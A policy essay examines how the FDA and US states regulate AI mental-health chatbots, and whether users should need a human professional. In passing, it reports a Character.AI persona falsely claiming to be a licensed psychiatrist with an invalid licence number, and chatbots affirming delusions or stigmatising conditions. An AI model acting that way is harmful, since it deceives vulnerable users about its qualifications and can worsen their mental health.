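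The FDA might test a device's competence before it goes on sale, roughly as medical schools and hospitals test doctors. The device would first go through standard test cases and then a clinical check, according to the FDA announcement. Crowell & Moring report that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. At the panel, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had warned against this, saying that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. But some harms are so rare that no affordable trial would detect them, so regulators will need monitoring after sale whatever they require before it. A prescription could help by giving each patient a clinician who can report problems, if the clinician hears about them.

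The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk in both ways, with refinements, and wants the rules to center on clinician oversight as long as that is practical. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for how safe and effective their devices are. They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

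Jacobson likewise told the panel that developers should be mainly accountable when a tool directly causes harm. But Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, said that liability now usually falls on whoever deploys the tool, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system.

Responsibility could be divided by what each side controls, with the developer responsible for what the chatbot tells Karim and the doctor for deciding that it suited him. But his depression might get worse in the following weeks even if the chatbot makes no obvious mistake, and an ordinary prescription doesn't require anyone to notice.

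## Which laws already require a professional?

The FDA can regulate a therapy chatbot as a medical device, but US states decide who may practise therapy. Seven states have restricted AI therapy since 2025, largely through this licensing power (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*). Illinois and Nevada did so in 2025, and Tennessee, Maine, Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island in 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) still listed the same seven in November.

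Some of these laws stop short of a ban. Rhode Island lets AI hold therapeutic conversations with people who have a professional, and Tennessee restricts only what companies claim about their products. An eighth state, Utah, relies mainly on disclosure.

### How tight a tie each state demands

The strictest laws come first in this table. Most of the statutes define therapeutic conversation broadly enough to include reassuring someone in distress.

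| State | May a therapist let AI hold therapeutic conversations between sessions? | May a company offer AI therapy without a professional? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | No | No | Fines up to $15,000 per violation; licensing boards |
| Illinois | No | No | Fines up to $10,000 per violation |
| Maine | No | No | Consumer law; licensing boards |
| Colorado | Only if the therapist takes part live | The law restricts its claims | Consumer law; licensing boards |
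| Vermont | If the therapist reviews and approves the services | No | Attorney general; private lawsuits; licensing boards |
| Rhode Island | Yes, within an established relationship | No | State health agency can investigate |
| Tennessee | The law sets no limit | Yes, if it doesn't present the AI as a professional | Private lawsuits |
| Utah | Yes, with disclosure | Yes, with disclosure | Fines up to $2,500 per violation |

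Ruth's coach would probably be illegal in Illinois, even if her therapist read every message. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids licensed professionals to let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". Her therapist could use AI to schedule appointments or prepare notes, and to draft a treatment plan if he reviewed and approved it.

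Illinois also forbids therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, the ban could cover software that scans a client's messages for suicidal thoughts and alerts the therapist. Colorado and Rhode Island borrowed much of the Illinois wording but left this ban out.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is stricter still and lets therapists use AI only for administrative tasks. Illinois has no exception for AI treatments authorised by the US health department or its Medicare agency, but the law firm Orrick reports that Maine's otherwise similar law does. As introduced, the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentioned Medicare's "innovation models". If the final wording is similar, Limbic's AI telephone therapy might be lawful in Maine as part of Medicare's ACCESS payment model.

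Rhode Island has come closest to legally restricting AI to people who already have a professional. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), a therapist may let AI hold therapeutic conversations only with a client who has an established relationship with a professional. The professional must have agreed to diagnose and treat the client, and the client must consent. Ruth, who has a therapist, could therefore use her coach, but Karim couldn't. Her therapist would be responsible for "reasonable therapeutic oversight" of her use, but not for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs.

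This relationship could still be loose. The Act doesn't require the professional and client to have met in person, set a minimum number of appointments, or define when a relationship ends. Karim might qualify after one video call with a clinician who agreed to treat him. The Act exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared. It sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, although the state health agency can investigate other violations and write more detailed rules.

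Another clause covers clients who use AI on their own. If Ruth mentions that she uses ChatGPT, her therapist may advise her about it and has to monitor her safety. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) warns that this will be hard to carry out because the Act doesn't define adequate monitoring. The clause also wouldn't help a client who, like Sophie Rottenberg, didn't tell her therapist about her conversations with a chatbot.

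Sources disagree about when the Rhode Island law took effect. Becker's Behavioral Health gives January 2027, but the Act was to take effect on passage, which Nixon Peabody dates to 22 June 2026. A separate Rhode Island law on companion chatbots takes effect in January 2027.

Tennessee's law forbids companies from advertising or claiming that an AI system can act as a qualified mental health professional, and it lets people sue over violations, according to LexBlog. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho passed a similar law at about the same time. Neither law requires users to have a professional.

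Utah doesn't require each user of a mental health chatbot to have a human professional, but it encourages companies to involve one when they build the product. A company can protect itself against some legal claims by filing a safety policy with the state, provided it involved a licensed therapist in developing and reviewing the chatbot, according to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*. The chatbot must also identify itself as AI before someone first uses it, again after a week's break, and whenever the user asks. Companies can't sell users' health details or use their messages to choose which advertisements to show them (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*).

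### Vermont's review-and-approval rule

Vermont's Act 156, *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, took effect on 17 June 2026. It forbids companies to offer mental health services, through AI or otherwise, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals may still use AI tools that comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but only if the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services".

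The Act doesn't specify when the professional must review and approve the services, or whether "services" means each reply, each conversation or the tool as a whole. Digital Health Insights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026) quotes a summary in which the professional "first reviews and approves" the services. That would rule out reviewing a conversation afterwards, but the Act doesn't include the word "first".

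The permission also covers software that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved, if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it. The Act doesn't make clear whether the professional must also review what the software does for each patient. If a recommendation is enough, Vermont requires a professional to be involved only once, as with an ordinary prescription.

Vermont also defines "mental health professional" very broadly. The term covers physicians, unlicensed psychotherapists, peer support providers and anyone else who provides mental health services professionally. Karim has no therapist, but under this Act his family doctor or a peer supporter could recommend an FDA-authorised product to him. (If the FDA required a prescription for it, he would still need someone who could write one.)

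By 15 January 2027, the state's AI advisory council must report to legislators on mental health professionals' use of AI. It could recommend clearer wording for the review rule.

### Colorado's real-time rule

The Colorado General Assembly's HB26-1195, *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026), took effect on 12 August 2026. It forbids therapists to let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients unless the therapist takes an active part in real time. Reviewing the conversation later doesn't count.

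AI may draft treatment plans if the therapist approves them, but later review is not enough when AI advises clients directly. This distinction makes some sense, because a therapist can correct a draft plan before the client follows it but can read a transcript only after the client has seen the AI's advice.

The Act exempts therapists who use or recommend many kinds of wellness tools, including those for self-help, coaching, journaling, therapeutic homework, mood monitoring and safety planning. To qualify, the tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and must clearly disclose that it isn't a substitute for clinical care.

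A second exemption covers products that the FDA has authorised to deliver behavioural health interventions. These products must meet the same two conditions, but companies usually seek FDA authorisation because their product treats a disorder. The FDA cleared Rejoyn for major depressive disorder and Motivista for schizophrenia, so neither seems to qualify.

A product outside the exemption can still be legal. An app that presents prewritten lessons might not count as AI, or might not hold therapeutic conversations, and in either case the real-time rule wouldn't apply. The rule would matter much more if the FDA authorised a prescription chatbot like the one its advisers discussed. A Colorado therapist couldn't let a depressed patient talk to it alone between sessions, however good the evidence for it, while a therapist in Vermont could prescribe or recommend it.

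The second exemption also covers low-risk software that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. But such an app still must not treat a disorder, and an app that doesn't treat one would probably qualify under the first exemption anyway.

For companies, the Act mainly restricts claims. They can't suggest that an AI provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services, or that its conversations are as confidential as therapy. The Act doesn't stop a company from offering Karim an unsupervised chatbot if it avoids these claims, although Becker's Behavioral Health describes the law as prohibiting AI therapy chatbots.

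### Ruth's coach under the two laws

Suppose Ruth opens her AI coach at 2 a.m. and practises a CBT exercise. Her therapist is asleep, but he can read the conversation on Monday and switch the coach off.

In Colorado, Ruth's coach is legal if it counts as a wellness tool and illegal if it treats her depression. The Act lists coaching and therapeutic homework among the exempt tools, which supports exempting her coach. The case for exemption would be stronger if the coach, like Grow Therapy's, had instructions not to diagnose anyone or change a treatment plan. But Ruth's therapist gives her CBT exercises as part of treating her depression. The Act doesn't define "treat", so a licensing board or court could reasonably decide either way.

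This uncertainty creates a bad incentive. If the company tested the coach in a trial and advertised that it reduced depression, the coach would look more like a treatment and might lose its exemption. The same could happen if Ruth's therapist adapted it closely to her symptoms. A generic coach that he recommends and never looks at again would probably be legally safer, but it would give Ruth less protection.

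A Colorado therapist could also argue that the conversation isn't therapeutic communication, because the definition covers only interactions in "a clinical or professional setting", a phrase Illinois and Rhode Island also use. Ruth's bedroom doesn't seem to be such a setting, but she got the coach through her therapist's company, and a court might consider that more important than where she was.

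Vermont's definition has no such phrase, so the answer there depends more on what "reviews and approves" means:

| What the therapist must approve | Could Ruth use the coach at 2 a.m.? |
|---|---|
| The coach and its exercises, once | Yes |
| Each conversation, afterwards | Yes, if he reads them all |
| Each reply, before she sees it | No, unless somebody is awake to approve it |

Under the second reading, it wouldn't be enough for a therapist to be able to read the conversations. Grow Therapy's private mode would also be a problem, because clients can use it to hide conversations from their therapists. The third reading fits the Act's stated purpose best, since legislators wanted these services delivered by professionals and "not independently by artificial intelligence systems". But it would make most coaches unusable between sessions. If legislators had wanted that, they could have required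 real-time participation, as Colorado did.

The coach has another possible defense in Vermont. The Act defines mental health services as working "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is a final clinical decision about diagnosis or treatment. A coach that talks to Ruth but leaves every such decision to her therapist might not provide mental health services. But this reading would also exclude many of the unsupervised chatbots the Act was meant to stop, so a court might be reluctant to accept it.

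### Why Ash left Illinois and ChatGPT didn't

Slingshot AI withdrew its chatbot Ash from Illinois after the state passed its law. People who download the app there see a message urging them to email their legislators. It says "misguided legislation" has banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm" (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, Associated Press).

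The company is largely right about who the law covers, though it has an interest in making this argument. Shastri notes that many of the state laws don't cover general-purpose chatbots, because their makers don't explicitly market them for therapy. Nevada's ban applies to AI "specifically programmed" to provide what would be mental health care if a person provided it. Karim could therefore lose access to a chatbot designed for emotional support but keep ChatGPT, which he may use for the same purpose.

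Another app, Earkick, stayed in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called parts of the law "very muddy". In September 2025 the company stopped describing its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care". The change may bring the app under the state's exception for self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, but it doesn't make the conversations any safer. Stephan said the app was never designed to prevent suicide.

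Ash may have had good reason to be more cautious. The Illinois law covers services that "improve" mental health as well as those that treat it, so a product could count as therapy in Illinois even if the FDA considered it a wellness app. The law also sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation without defining a violation. A company could probably survive a single fine for offering an illegal product, but if regulators counted 1,000 conversations separately, the maximum would be $10 million.

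Ruth's coach is a better example than Ash of how these laws treat supervised tools, because Ash had no professional supervising each user. In Illinois, her therapist can't give her a coach whose conversations he can read, but she can talk to ChatGPT with nobody reading. Under many of these laws, he could lose his licence for a violation, a penalty that doesn't apply to the maker of a general-purpose chatbot because it has no therapy licence.

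Ruth may trust the coach more than ChatGPT because her therapist recommended it, and she may assume that he has checked it. That is a reason to hold tools from therapists to a higher standard. It would justify requiring him to understand the tool and respond to alerts, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid him to offer it.

### What supporters of the laws reply

Supporters mostly argue that only qualified people should provide therapy. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois agency that enforces the law, told Shastri that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". In *Rep. Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (Illinois House Democrats, 2025), Hernandez compares AI therapy to a chatbot imitating a doctor and diagnosing stomach pain. Gretchen Rydin, who sponsored Colorado's law, told Digital Health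 Insights that patients are mistaking AI chatbots for legitimate therapy.

This is a good argument against letting a chatbot pretend to be a therapist. But Ruth knows her coach is software, and she already has a therapist. Treto's objection also isn't a reason to forbid a qualified therapist who remains responsible for Ruth's care from using the coach as part of it.

Kyle Hillman, a lobbyist who worked on the Illinois and Nevada bills through the National Association of Social Workers, rejects the idea that chatbots can make up for a shortage of therapists. He says that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but that it is "such a privileged position" to offer a bot to someone with serious mental illness or suicidal thoughts. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the association's Nevada chapter says that it led the campaign there and that the law would protect public safety and the integrity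 of licensed professionals.

Maine's bill seems to do less than its sponsor promised. Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* said the measure would ensure that chatbots such as ChatGPT couldn't replace live therapists. The bill stops therapists from using ChatGPT to replace live therapy and companies from offering AI as therapy, but it doesn't stop someone from opening ChatGPT and describing their week.

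Supporters could point out that states also regulate general-purpose and companion chatbots through other laws, but none of these laws requires a professional either. Nebraska requires any conversational AI service to disclose that it is AI and forbids it to present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. New York requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and Rhode Island's companion law will do much the same from January 2027. But Nixon Peabody notes that the Rhode Island law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which might include ChatGPT.

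Regulators and supporters of the Illinois and Nevada laws told Shastri they were open to changes. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team suggested one by pointing out that Illinois gives developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. The free-market Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly warns that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective treatment. AI therapy has not yet been proven safe without supervision, but a law with no approval process would still block a product after someone had proved it safe.

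### Enforcement so far

Some of the clearest examples of enforcement come from two states without AI therapy laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to AI characters, for practising medicine without a licence. According to Lopopolo, a state investigator posing as a patient talked to a character called Emilie, which claimed to be a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania, gave an invalid licence number and offered to assess whether medication might help. The state asked a court to stop the company from presenting its bots as medical providers, and Character.AI had until 1 September to respond.

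In August 2025, Texas opened an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio under consumer-protection law, over claims that they marketed themselves as mental health tools.

These cases suggest that a state can use older laws to act against a chatbot with a fake licence. Those laws would be much harder to use against a chatbot that comforts Karim without claiming to be a professional. They also don't help Ruth's therapist work out whether he may offer her a coach. He would need a ruling or official guidance on terms such as "treat" and "reviews and approves".

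### England and Germany

England and Germany involve professionals through their public health systems, without a ban like the one in Illinois. The NHS provides a supporter alongside its digital programmes, and German insurers pay for listed apps for people with a diagnosis. Both systems set conditions on what the public pays for, which gives companies a reason to comply, whereas most of the US state laws rely on penalties.

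The laws differ most clearly on tools like Limbic Care, the homework chatbot that NHS therapists offered their patients. A therapist who offered it in Illinois would probably break the law. In Colorado, its legality would depend on whether the homework counted as treatment. In Rhode Island, it would probably be legal because the patients already had a therapist.

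## Who loses access, and is the loss justified?

Rhode Island's law lets Ruth keep her coach but denies Karim access. The number of people in his position depends on what counts as having a professional. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, estimates that 50.9% of the 54.6 million American adults with a mental illness in 2025 received treatment that year, which leaves nearly 27 million who didn't.

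The restriction would probably also exclude some adults who count as treated. Medication was the most common treatment, according to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026), so many treated adults may have a prescriber but no therapist. Someone who finished therapy in January also counts as treated for the whole year, though the restriction could exclude them by spring.

Most adults with an untreated mental illness don't report wanting treatment. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don't Lie* reports that only 21% of them, or about six million people, perceived an unmet need for it in 2024. Among adolescents with untreated major depression, the share was 42%. Some who perceived no unmet need might still use an AI coach, since people can want someone to talk to without thinking they need treatment.

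### Who goes without treatment in the United States

SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025) breaks down the figures for 2024 by group. The 2024 figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures because the survey changed.

| Adults with a mental illness in 2024 | Share who received treatment |
|---|---|
| White | 57.9% |
| Hispanic | 44.1% |
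| Black | 38.5% |
| Asian | 32.5% |
| Income at least twice the poverty line | 55.5% |
| Income between one and two times the poverty line | 45.8% |
| Income below the poverty line | 48.8% |
| Aged 18–25 | 49.9% |
| Aged 26–49 | 53.0% |
| Aged 50 or older | 52.0% |

The racial gaps remained after SAMHSA adjusted for income, education, age, sex and location. It didn't adjust for insurance, which might explain part of the gaps. The gap for the poorest adults disappeared after adjustment, but people just above the poverty line were still less likely to get treatment. This may be because Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, covers more of the poorest group. Age made no significant difference.

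Among adults who seriously thought about suicide in 2024, 53.8% of those with insurance received treatment, compared with 26.1% of those without it, according to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026). In KFF's poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI for their mental health.

About 137 million Americans, or 40% of the population, live in an area with an official shortage of mental health professionals, according to *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025*, a report by HRSA, the US agency that tracks the health workforce. Some of them have care, but ending the official shortage wouldn't give everyone a therapist. KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* reports that ending it would take 6,800 more practitioners, or about one for every 20,000 residents of these areas.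 If a fifth of those residents have a mental illness, each new practitioner would have about 4,000 potential patients.

In 2021, 45% of rural counties had no psychologist, compared with 16% of urban ones. Yet SAMHSA found no significant difference in treatment rates between urban and rural areas. HRSA reports that rural residents more often get mental health care from a primary care provider, which may partly explain the similar rates. A rule that accepted only therapists would therefore exclude many rural patients who would qualify if family doctors also counted.

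### People who avoid professionals

More therapists wouldn't help everyone. SAMHSA asked people who felt an unmet need for mental health treatment in 2025 why they hadn't received any. The most common reason was that they thought they should have been able to handle the problem on their own (72.9%), ahead of cost (61.4%) and lack of time (48.3%). Someone who wants to manage alone might accept a self-help tool but refuse it if they had to see a therapist first.

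Stigma also keeps some people from seeing a professional. Among people who felt they needed treatment for drug or alcohol use but didn't get it, 41.4% worried about what others would think or say. Someone with this worry who could use an AI coach only after telling a professional about their drinking would have to make the disclosure they were avoiding.

Others avoid therapy because they fear what a therapist might write down. Many therapists keep very short notes, whereas a chatbot company may store every word, so a chatbot used without a therapist can leave a much fuller record even if it seems safer. Frederic Reamer, an expert on the ethics of AI in the therapy professions, told ClearHealthCosts that lawyers can subpoena exchanges with an AI platform and that a judge can order the company to identify an anonymous user. He also believes, though he isn't a lawyer, that many of these platforms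 fall outside HIPAA. People who avoid therapy to protect their privacy may therefore need privacy rules for chatbots more than they need open access.

Teenagers may need a parent's permission to see a professional. Since July 2024, Idaho has required parental consent for almost any medical treatment of a minor. Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s parental consent law impedes 988 suicide crisis hotline access* (2025) reports that the law has hampered access to the state's crisis line, which more than 1,500 people aged 5 to 17 contacted in the law's first year. Restricting AI to people who already have a professional would extend that consent requirement to AI tools. This would protect many children, since a parent might notice that a 14-year-old was spending every evening with a chatbot. But it would shut out teenagers who are afraid to tell their parents what is wrong, or whose parents are the cause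 of it.

### The gap between rich and poor countries

A tether would exclude far more people in poorer countries. WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), a World Health Organization survey of governments, gives these figures for the median country in each income group:

| Country income | Mental health workers per 100,000 people | Psychologists per 100,000 people | Government spending on mental health, per person |
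|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 0.1 | $0.04 |
| Lower-middle | 2.4 | 0.3 | $0.34 |
| Upper-middle | 19.3 | 4.0 | $2.35 |
| High | 67.2 | 9.0 | $65.89 |

If every mental health worker supervised 100 people using an AI coach, the restriction would give access to 110 of every 100,000 people in the typical low-income country and 6,720 in the typical high-income country. About one person in eight worldwide, or 12,500 per 100,000, has a mental disorder, so the restriction would exclude many people who need help in rich countries and nearly all of them in poor ones.

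Many people who see a professional get very little care. WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) cites an estimate that only 9% of people with depression received minimally adequate treatment in 2021. Minimally adequate treatment meant a month of medication with four visits to a doctor, or eight visits for psychotherapy. The share was 27% in high-income countries and below 5% in 90 countries. WHO had earlier estimated that 29% of people with psychosis received mental health services worldwide, 71% in high-income countries and 12% in low-income ones. The Atlas gives a newer global average of 41%, but only 22 countries supplied usable data, so the apparent rise may not be real.

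In low-income countries, lifting the restriction wouldn't give most people access, because only 27% of the population was online in 2024, compared with 93% in high-income countries. An AI coach available to anyone would mainly reach people who already had a phone, an internet connection and a language the model handled well.

### The equity objection

Critics of a tether can argue as follows:

1. People who are uninsured, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or who live in poorer countries, are less likely to have a professional.
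2. A tether gives the AI only to people who have one.
3. The people who get the least care will therefore also get the least help from AI.
4. If the AI would help them without a professional, the tether leaves them worse off than they could be and widens the gap.
5. A rule with that effect needs a strong justification, such as preventing a greater harm.

Requiring users of an AI coach to be in treatment already could widen the gap between racial groups. According to SAMHSA's figures, a rule that accepted any kind of treatment would admit about 579 of every 1,000 White adults with a mental illness, but only 385 of every 1,000 Black adults and 325 of every 1,000 Asian adults. If everyone eligible used the coach and it lowered each user's PHQ-9 score by one point, the average score would fall by 0.58 points among White adults with a mental illness and 0.39 among Black adults. Without the requirement,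 it would fall by a full point in both groups.

The argument depends heavily on the AI helping people who use it without a professional. The results of older unguided programmes and of Kuta and colleagues' chatbot trial make this plausible for depression, but there is much less evidence for people with severe or complicated conditions.

The objection is also stronger against a law than against one company's policy. Grow Therapy offers its coach only to its own clients, but another company could still offer one to Karim, whereas Rhode Island's law bars companies from offering him AI therapy.

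### The reply from safety

Supporters can reply that an error does the most damage to someone who has nobody to catch it. Suppose Ruth and Karim both stop sleeping and decide to give away their savings, and the AI coach calls the plan generous. Ruth's therapist might read the conversation or notice her rapid speech at the next session. Karim has no therapist and might go through with it. If the coach harms people like Karim more often than it helps them, giving them equal access doesn't benefit them.

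The restriction may also exclude many people at high risk, such as uninsured adults with suicidal thoughts. Psychiatric Times describes Stanford research in which chatbots showed more stigma towards some conditions, including schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. Someone with one of these conditions and no professional could get a worse answer and have nobody to correct it.

This is the best argument for requiring supervision by a human professional, and it would justify that requirement for a tool that was dangerous without it. But it doesn't show that users should have to find the supervisor themselves. A drug that requires regular blood tests is more dangerous for people who can't get the tests. That may be a reason not to give them the drug, but it is a better reason to provide the tests. Likewise, a company could assign Karim someone to watch for trouble.

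The reply also assumes that the professional would catch the error. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist couldn't, because she didn't know what Sophie was typing. If Karim uses ChatGPT instead of the coach, he still has nobody to catch ChatGPT's errors.

### What people would use instead

People who lose access to an AI coach can easily switch to a general-purpose chatbot. A Pew Research Center survey cited by Psychiatric Times found that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and a quarter use them daily. ClearHealthCosts lists about a dozen emotional-support apps, including Ash, Youper and Elomia. Restricting one company's coach to people who already have a human professional would have little effect if others could download one of these instead.

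Kuta and colleagues' trial suggests that the coach may not further improve symptoms for someone who already talks to ChatGPT about their depression. The coach might still be safer, but it could lose some of that advantage if a company opened it to people without therapists. If Karim used a coach like Grow's without a therapist, its safety alerts would reach nobody unless the company appointed someone to receive them.

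People who currently use nothing have more to gain from access than people who already confide in a chatbot, but access also exposes them to a new risk. They may have avoided ChatGPT because they don't trust it, yet trust an AI coach that a regulator or health system has approved. The safety argument for restricting access is therefore more persuasive for them.

Nobody knows how many people a tether would push towards general-purpose chatbots. Researchers could estimate this by comparing how often people in Illinois and in neighbouring states discussed their mental health with ChatGPT before and after the Illinois law, though they would probably need data from OpenAI.

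### An example with 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people need help and 500 of them have a professional. Those 500 can use the coach whether or not access requires a professional. Opening the coach to the other 500 lowers their PHQ-9 scores by one point on average, compared with whatever they do now. But some people who have a professional quit care because they no longer need it to keep the coach, and each of them ends up four points worse off.

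The 500 people without a professional gain 500 points in total. Each person who quits care loses 4 points, so 125 people quitting would cancel that gain. Opening the coach therefore reduces symptoms overall if fewer than 125 of the 500 people in care quit because of it.

| Average gain without a professional | Loss for each person who quits | Number of quitters that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
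| 1 point | 4 points | 125 |
| 1 point | 2 points | 250 |
| 0.5 points | 4 points | About 62 |
| 0.2 points | 4 points | 25 |
| None | 4 points | 0 |

The result is very sensitive to the average gain, which depends on what people are doing now. If half of the 500 currently use nothing and gain two points each, while the other half already use ChatGPT and gain nothing, the average is one point. Kuta and colleagues' result implies a gain of roughly two points for people who otherwise had no chatbot. But their participants had volunteered for a trial, and many people offered a coach outside a trial would never open it.

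Four points may overestimate the loss. In Karyotaki and colleagues' analysis, having a supporter added only about one point of benefit for someone with Ruth's score, and about two for the most severely depressed patient. But people who quit care can lose much more than a supporter, and someone who stopped taking an effective drug because they no longer saw the prescriber could lose more than four points.

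The number of people who would quit is also unknown. Ueda found that 16% of AI users in counselling said they now saw their professional less often, which would be 80 of the 500. But seeing a therapist less often isn't quitting, and the chatbot may not have been the reason. People can already quit therapy for ChatGPT, so only the additional people who would quit because the coach was open should count against opening it. A tether probably keeps a few people in care, because they would lose the coach if they left.

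The example leaves out people who are looking for a professional and would stop looking once they had the coach. If 50 people stopped looking and each missed a four-point improvement, the gain would shrink by 200 points, and only 75 people would have to quit care to cancel the rest.

It also leaves out rare disasters. Opening the coach could lead to a suicide attempt among the 500 people, or prevent one by alerting somebody to a danger that would have stayed private on ChatGPT. A one-point average improvement doesn't compensate for a death, and nobody knows whether opening the coach would cause severe harm more often than it prevented it.

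### When other requirements for a professional ended

The United States has recently loosened several other requirements to see a professional. Since October 2022, adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss have been able to buy hearing aids without an examination or a professional fitting. A small randomised trial by De Sousa and colleagues, published in 2023, found that after six weeks, people who fitted a hearing aid themselves did about as well as people whose audiologist fitted the same device. But early uptake of hearing aids sold this way was modest. The change probably helps mainly people who can set up a device with a phone app, while children and people with severe hearing loss still need a professional.

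In 2023 the FDA allowed pharmacies and shops to sell naloxone nasal spray, which reverses opioid overdoses, without a prescription. Many states had already made naloxone easier to get from a pharmacist. In 2019, Abouk, Pacula and Powell found that a few years after states let pharmacists supply it on their own authority, opioid deaths in those states were about a third lower than they would otherwise have been, though other differences between the states may explain some of this. The over-the-counter spray initially cost about $45 for two doses, so many of the people most likely to need it still depended on free supplies.

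Naloxone was unusually well suited to open sale because it does almost nothing to someone who hasn't taken opioids, although it can cause severe withdrawal in someone dependent on them. A chatbot's mistakes can be much harder to notice, especially if it affirms a user's delusion for weeks.

Two other changes removed paperwork but still required a prescriber. Until 2025, US patients taking clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that other drugs haven't helped, had to be in a national monitoring programme. It required reports of blood tests because the drug can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells. The FDA ended the programme but still recommends the tests. Patients who used to miss doses because of late paperwork should benefit. The reaction is rare, so it will take time to find out whether more patients are harmed.

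Clinicians also used to need a special licence, the X-waiver, to prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction. Congress abolished it at the end of 2022. Chua and colleagues found that more clinicians prescribed the drug in the following year but the number of patients receiving it barely changed, so the waiver was evidently not the only obstacle. SAMHSA estimates that in 2025 only 15.7% of people with opioid use disorder received any medication for it.

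Hearing aids are the closest comparison with an AI coach, since people use them for years without supervision and judge for themselves whether their problem is mild enough. They support a cautious case for open access, but a badly fitted hearing aid is much less dangerous than bad advice to someone who is suicidal. The buprenorphine case is a reason not to expect too much from changing the rules alone. An AI coach, and any harm it causes, could spread faster because each extra user costs so little.

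### Letting Karim in without leaving him alone

Regulators could also choose something between a tether and fully open access. The main compromises would treat Karim, who scores 14 on the PHQ-9, very differently:

| Design | Could Karim use the coach? | Who could respond at 2 a.m.? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call clinicians | Yes | A clinician who doesn't know him | May miss slow changes |
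| Trained coaches | Yes | Nobody, unless the service adds night staff | Needs a large new workforce |
| Access while on a waiting list | Only if he can join one | Depends on the clinic | Excludes people who can't or won't seek treatment |
| Open access for mild symptoms only | No | Nobody, unless the service adds night staff | Excludes people who need more help |

*On-call clinicians* would receive alerts from everyone who used the coach, not just from their own patients. At the lower alert rate estimated earlier, a service with 100,000 users would need eight or nine full-time staff. At $150,000 each a year, nine would cost $13.50 per user annually. If a higher-risk group needed five staff on duty at all times, the service would have to employ about 22, at $33 per user. ClearHealthCosts reports that Talkspace, an online therapy company, has launched a chatbot called Tee that is supposed to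 let a clinician step in when a conversation turns too negative.

This design would provide help in a crisis at a price many services could afford. But the clinicians could phone Karim only if he had given his number, and users who wanted to stay anonymous might not give theirs. Differing state rules also make it harder for US clinicians to work across state lines, so a national service might need staff licensed in many states. And an alert system may not detect that Karim has gradually become more dependent on the coach.

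A trained coach who checked in every week would have a better chance of noticing a problem. Trials of older programmes suggest that coaches can keep people engaged about as well as clinicians can, but coaches would need a clinician to call when something looked wrong. A coach who spent 30 hours a week with users, at 15 minutes each, could support 120 people. At that rate, supporting the six million untreated American adults who felt an unmet need in 2024 would take about 51,000 coaches, roughly half the number of US psychologists with doctorates.

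This design would need many coaches, but training them should be faster than training psychologists. WHO recommends training and supervising community workers to provide psychological counselling, which makes the design especially relevant to poorer countries. Somebody would have to pay the coaches, though, and HRSA reports that in 2023 Medicaid didn't cover peer support, which is provided by people who have experienced mental illness or addiction themselves, in eight US states and territories.

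Giving people access while they are on a waiting list would relax the requirement to have a professional without removing it. The average US wait for mental health and addiction services is 48 days, according to HRSA. Therabot's users improved within four weeks, so an AI coach could help some people before their first appointment. The clinic could briefly assess new patients when they joined the list, exclude those for whom the coach was unsuitable, and phone anyone whose scores got worse.

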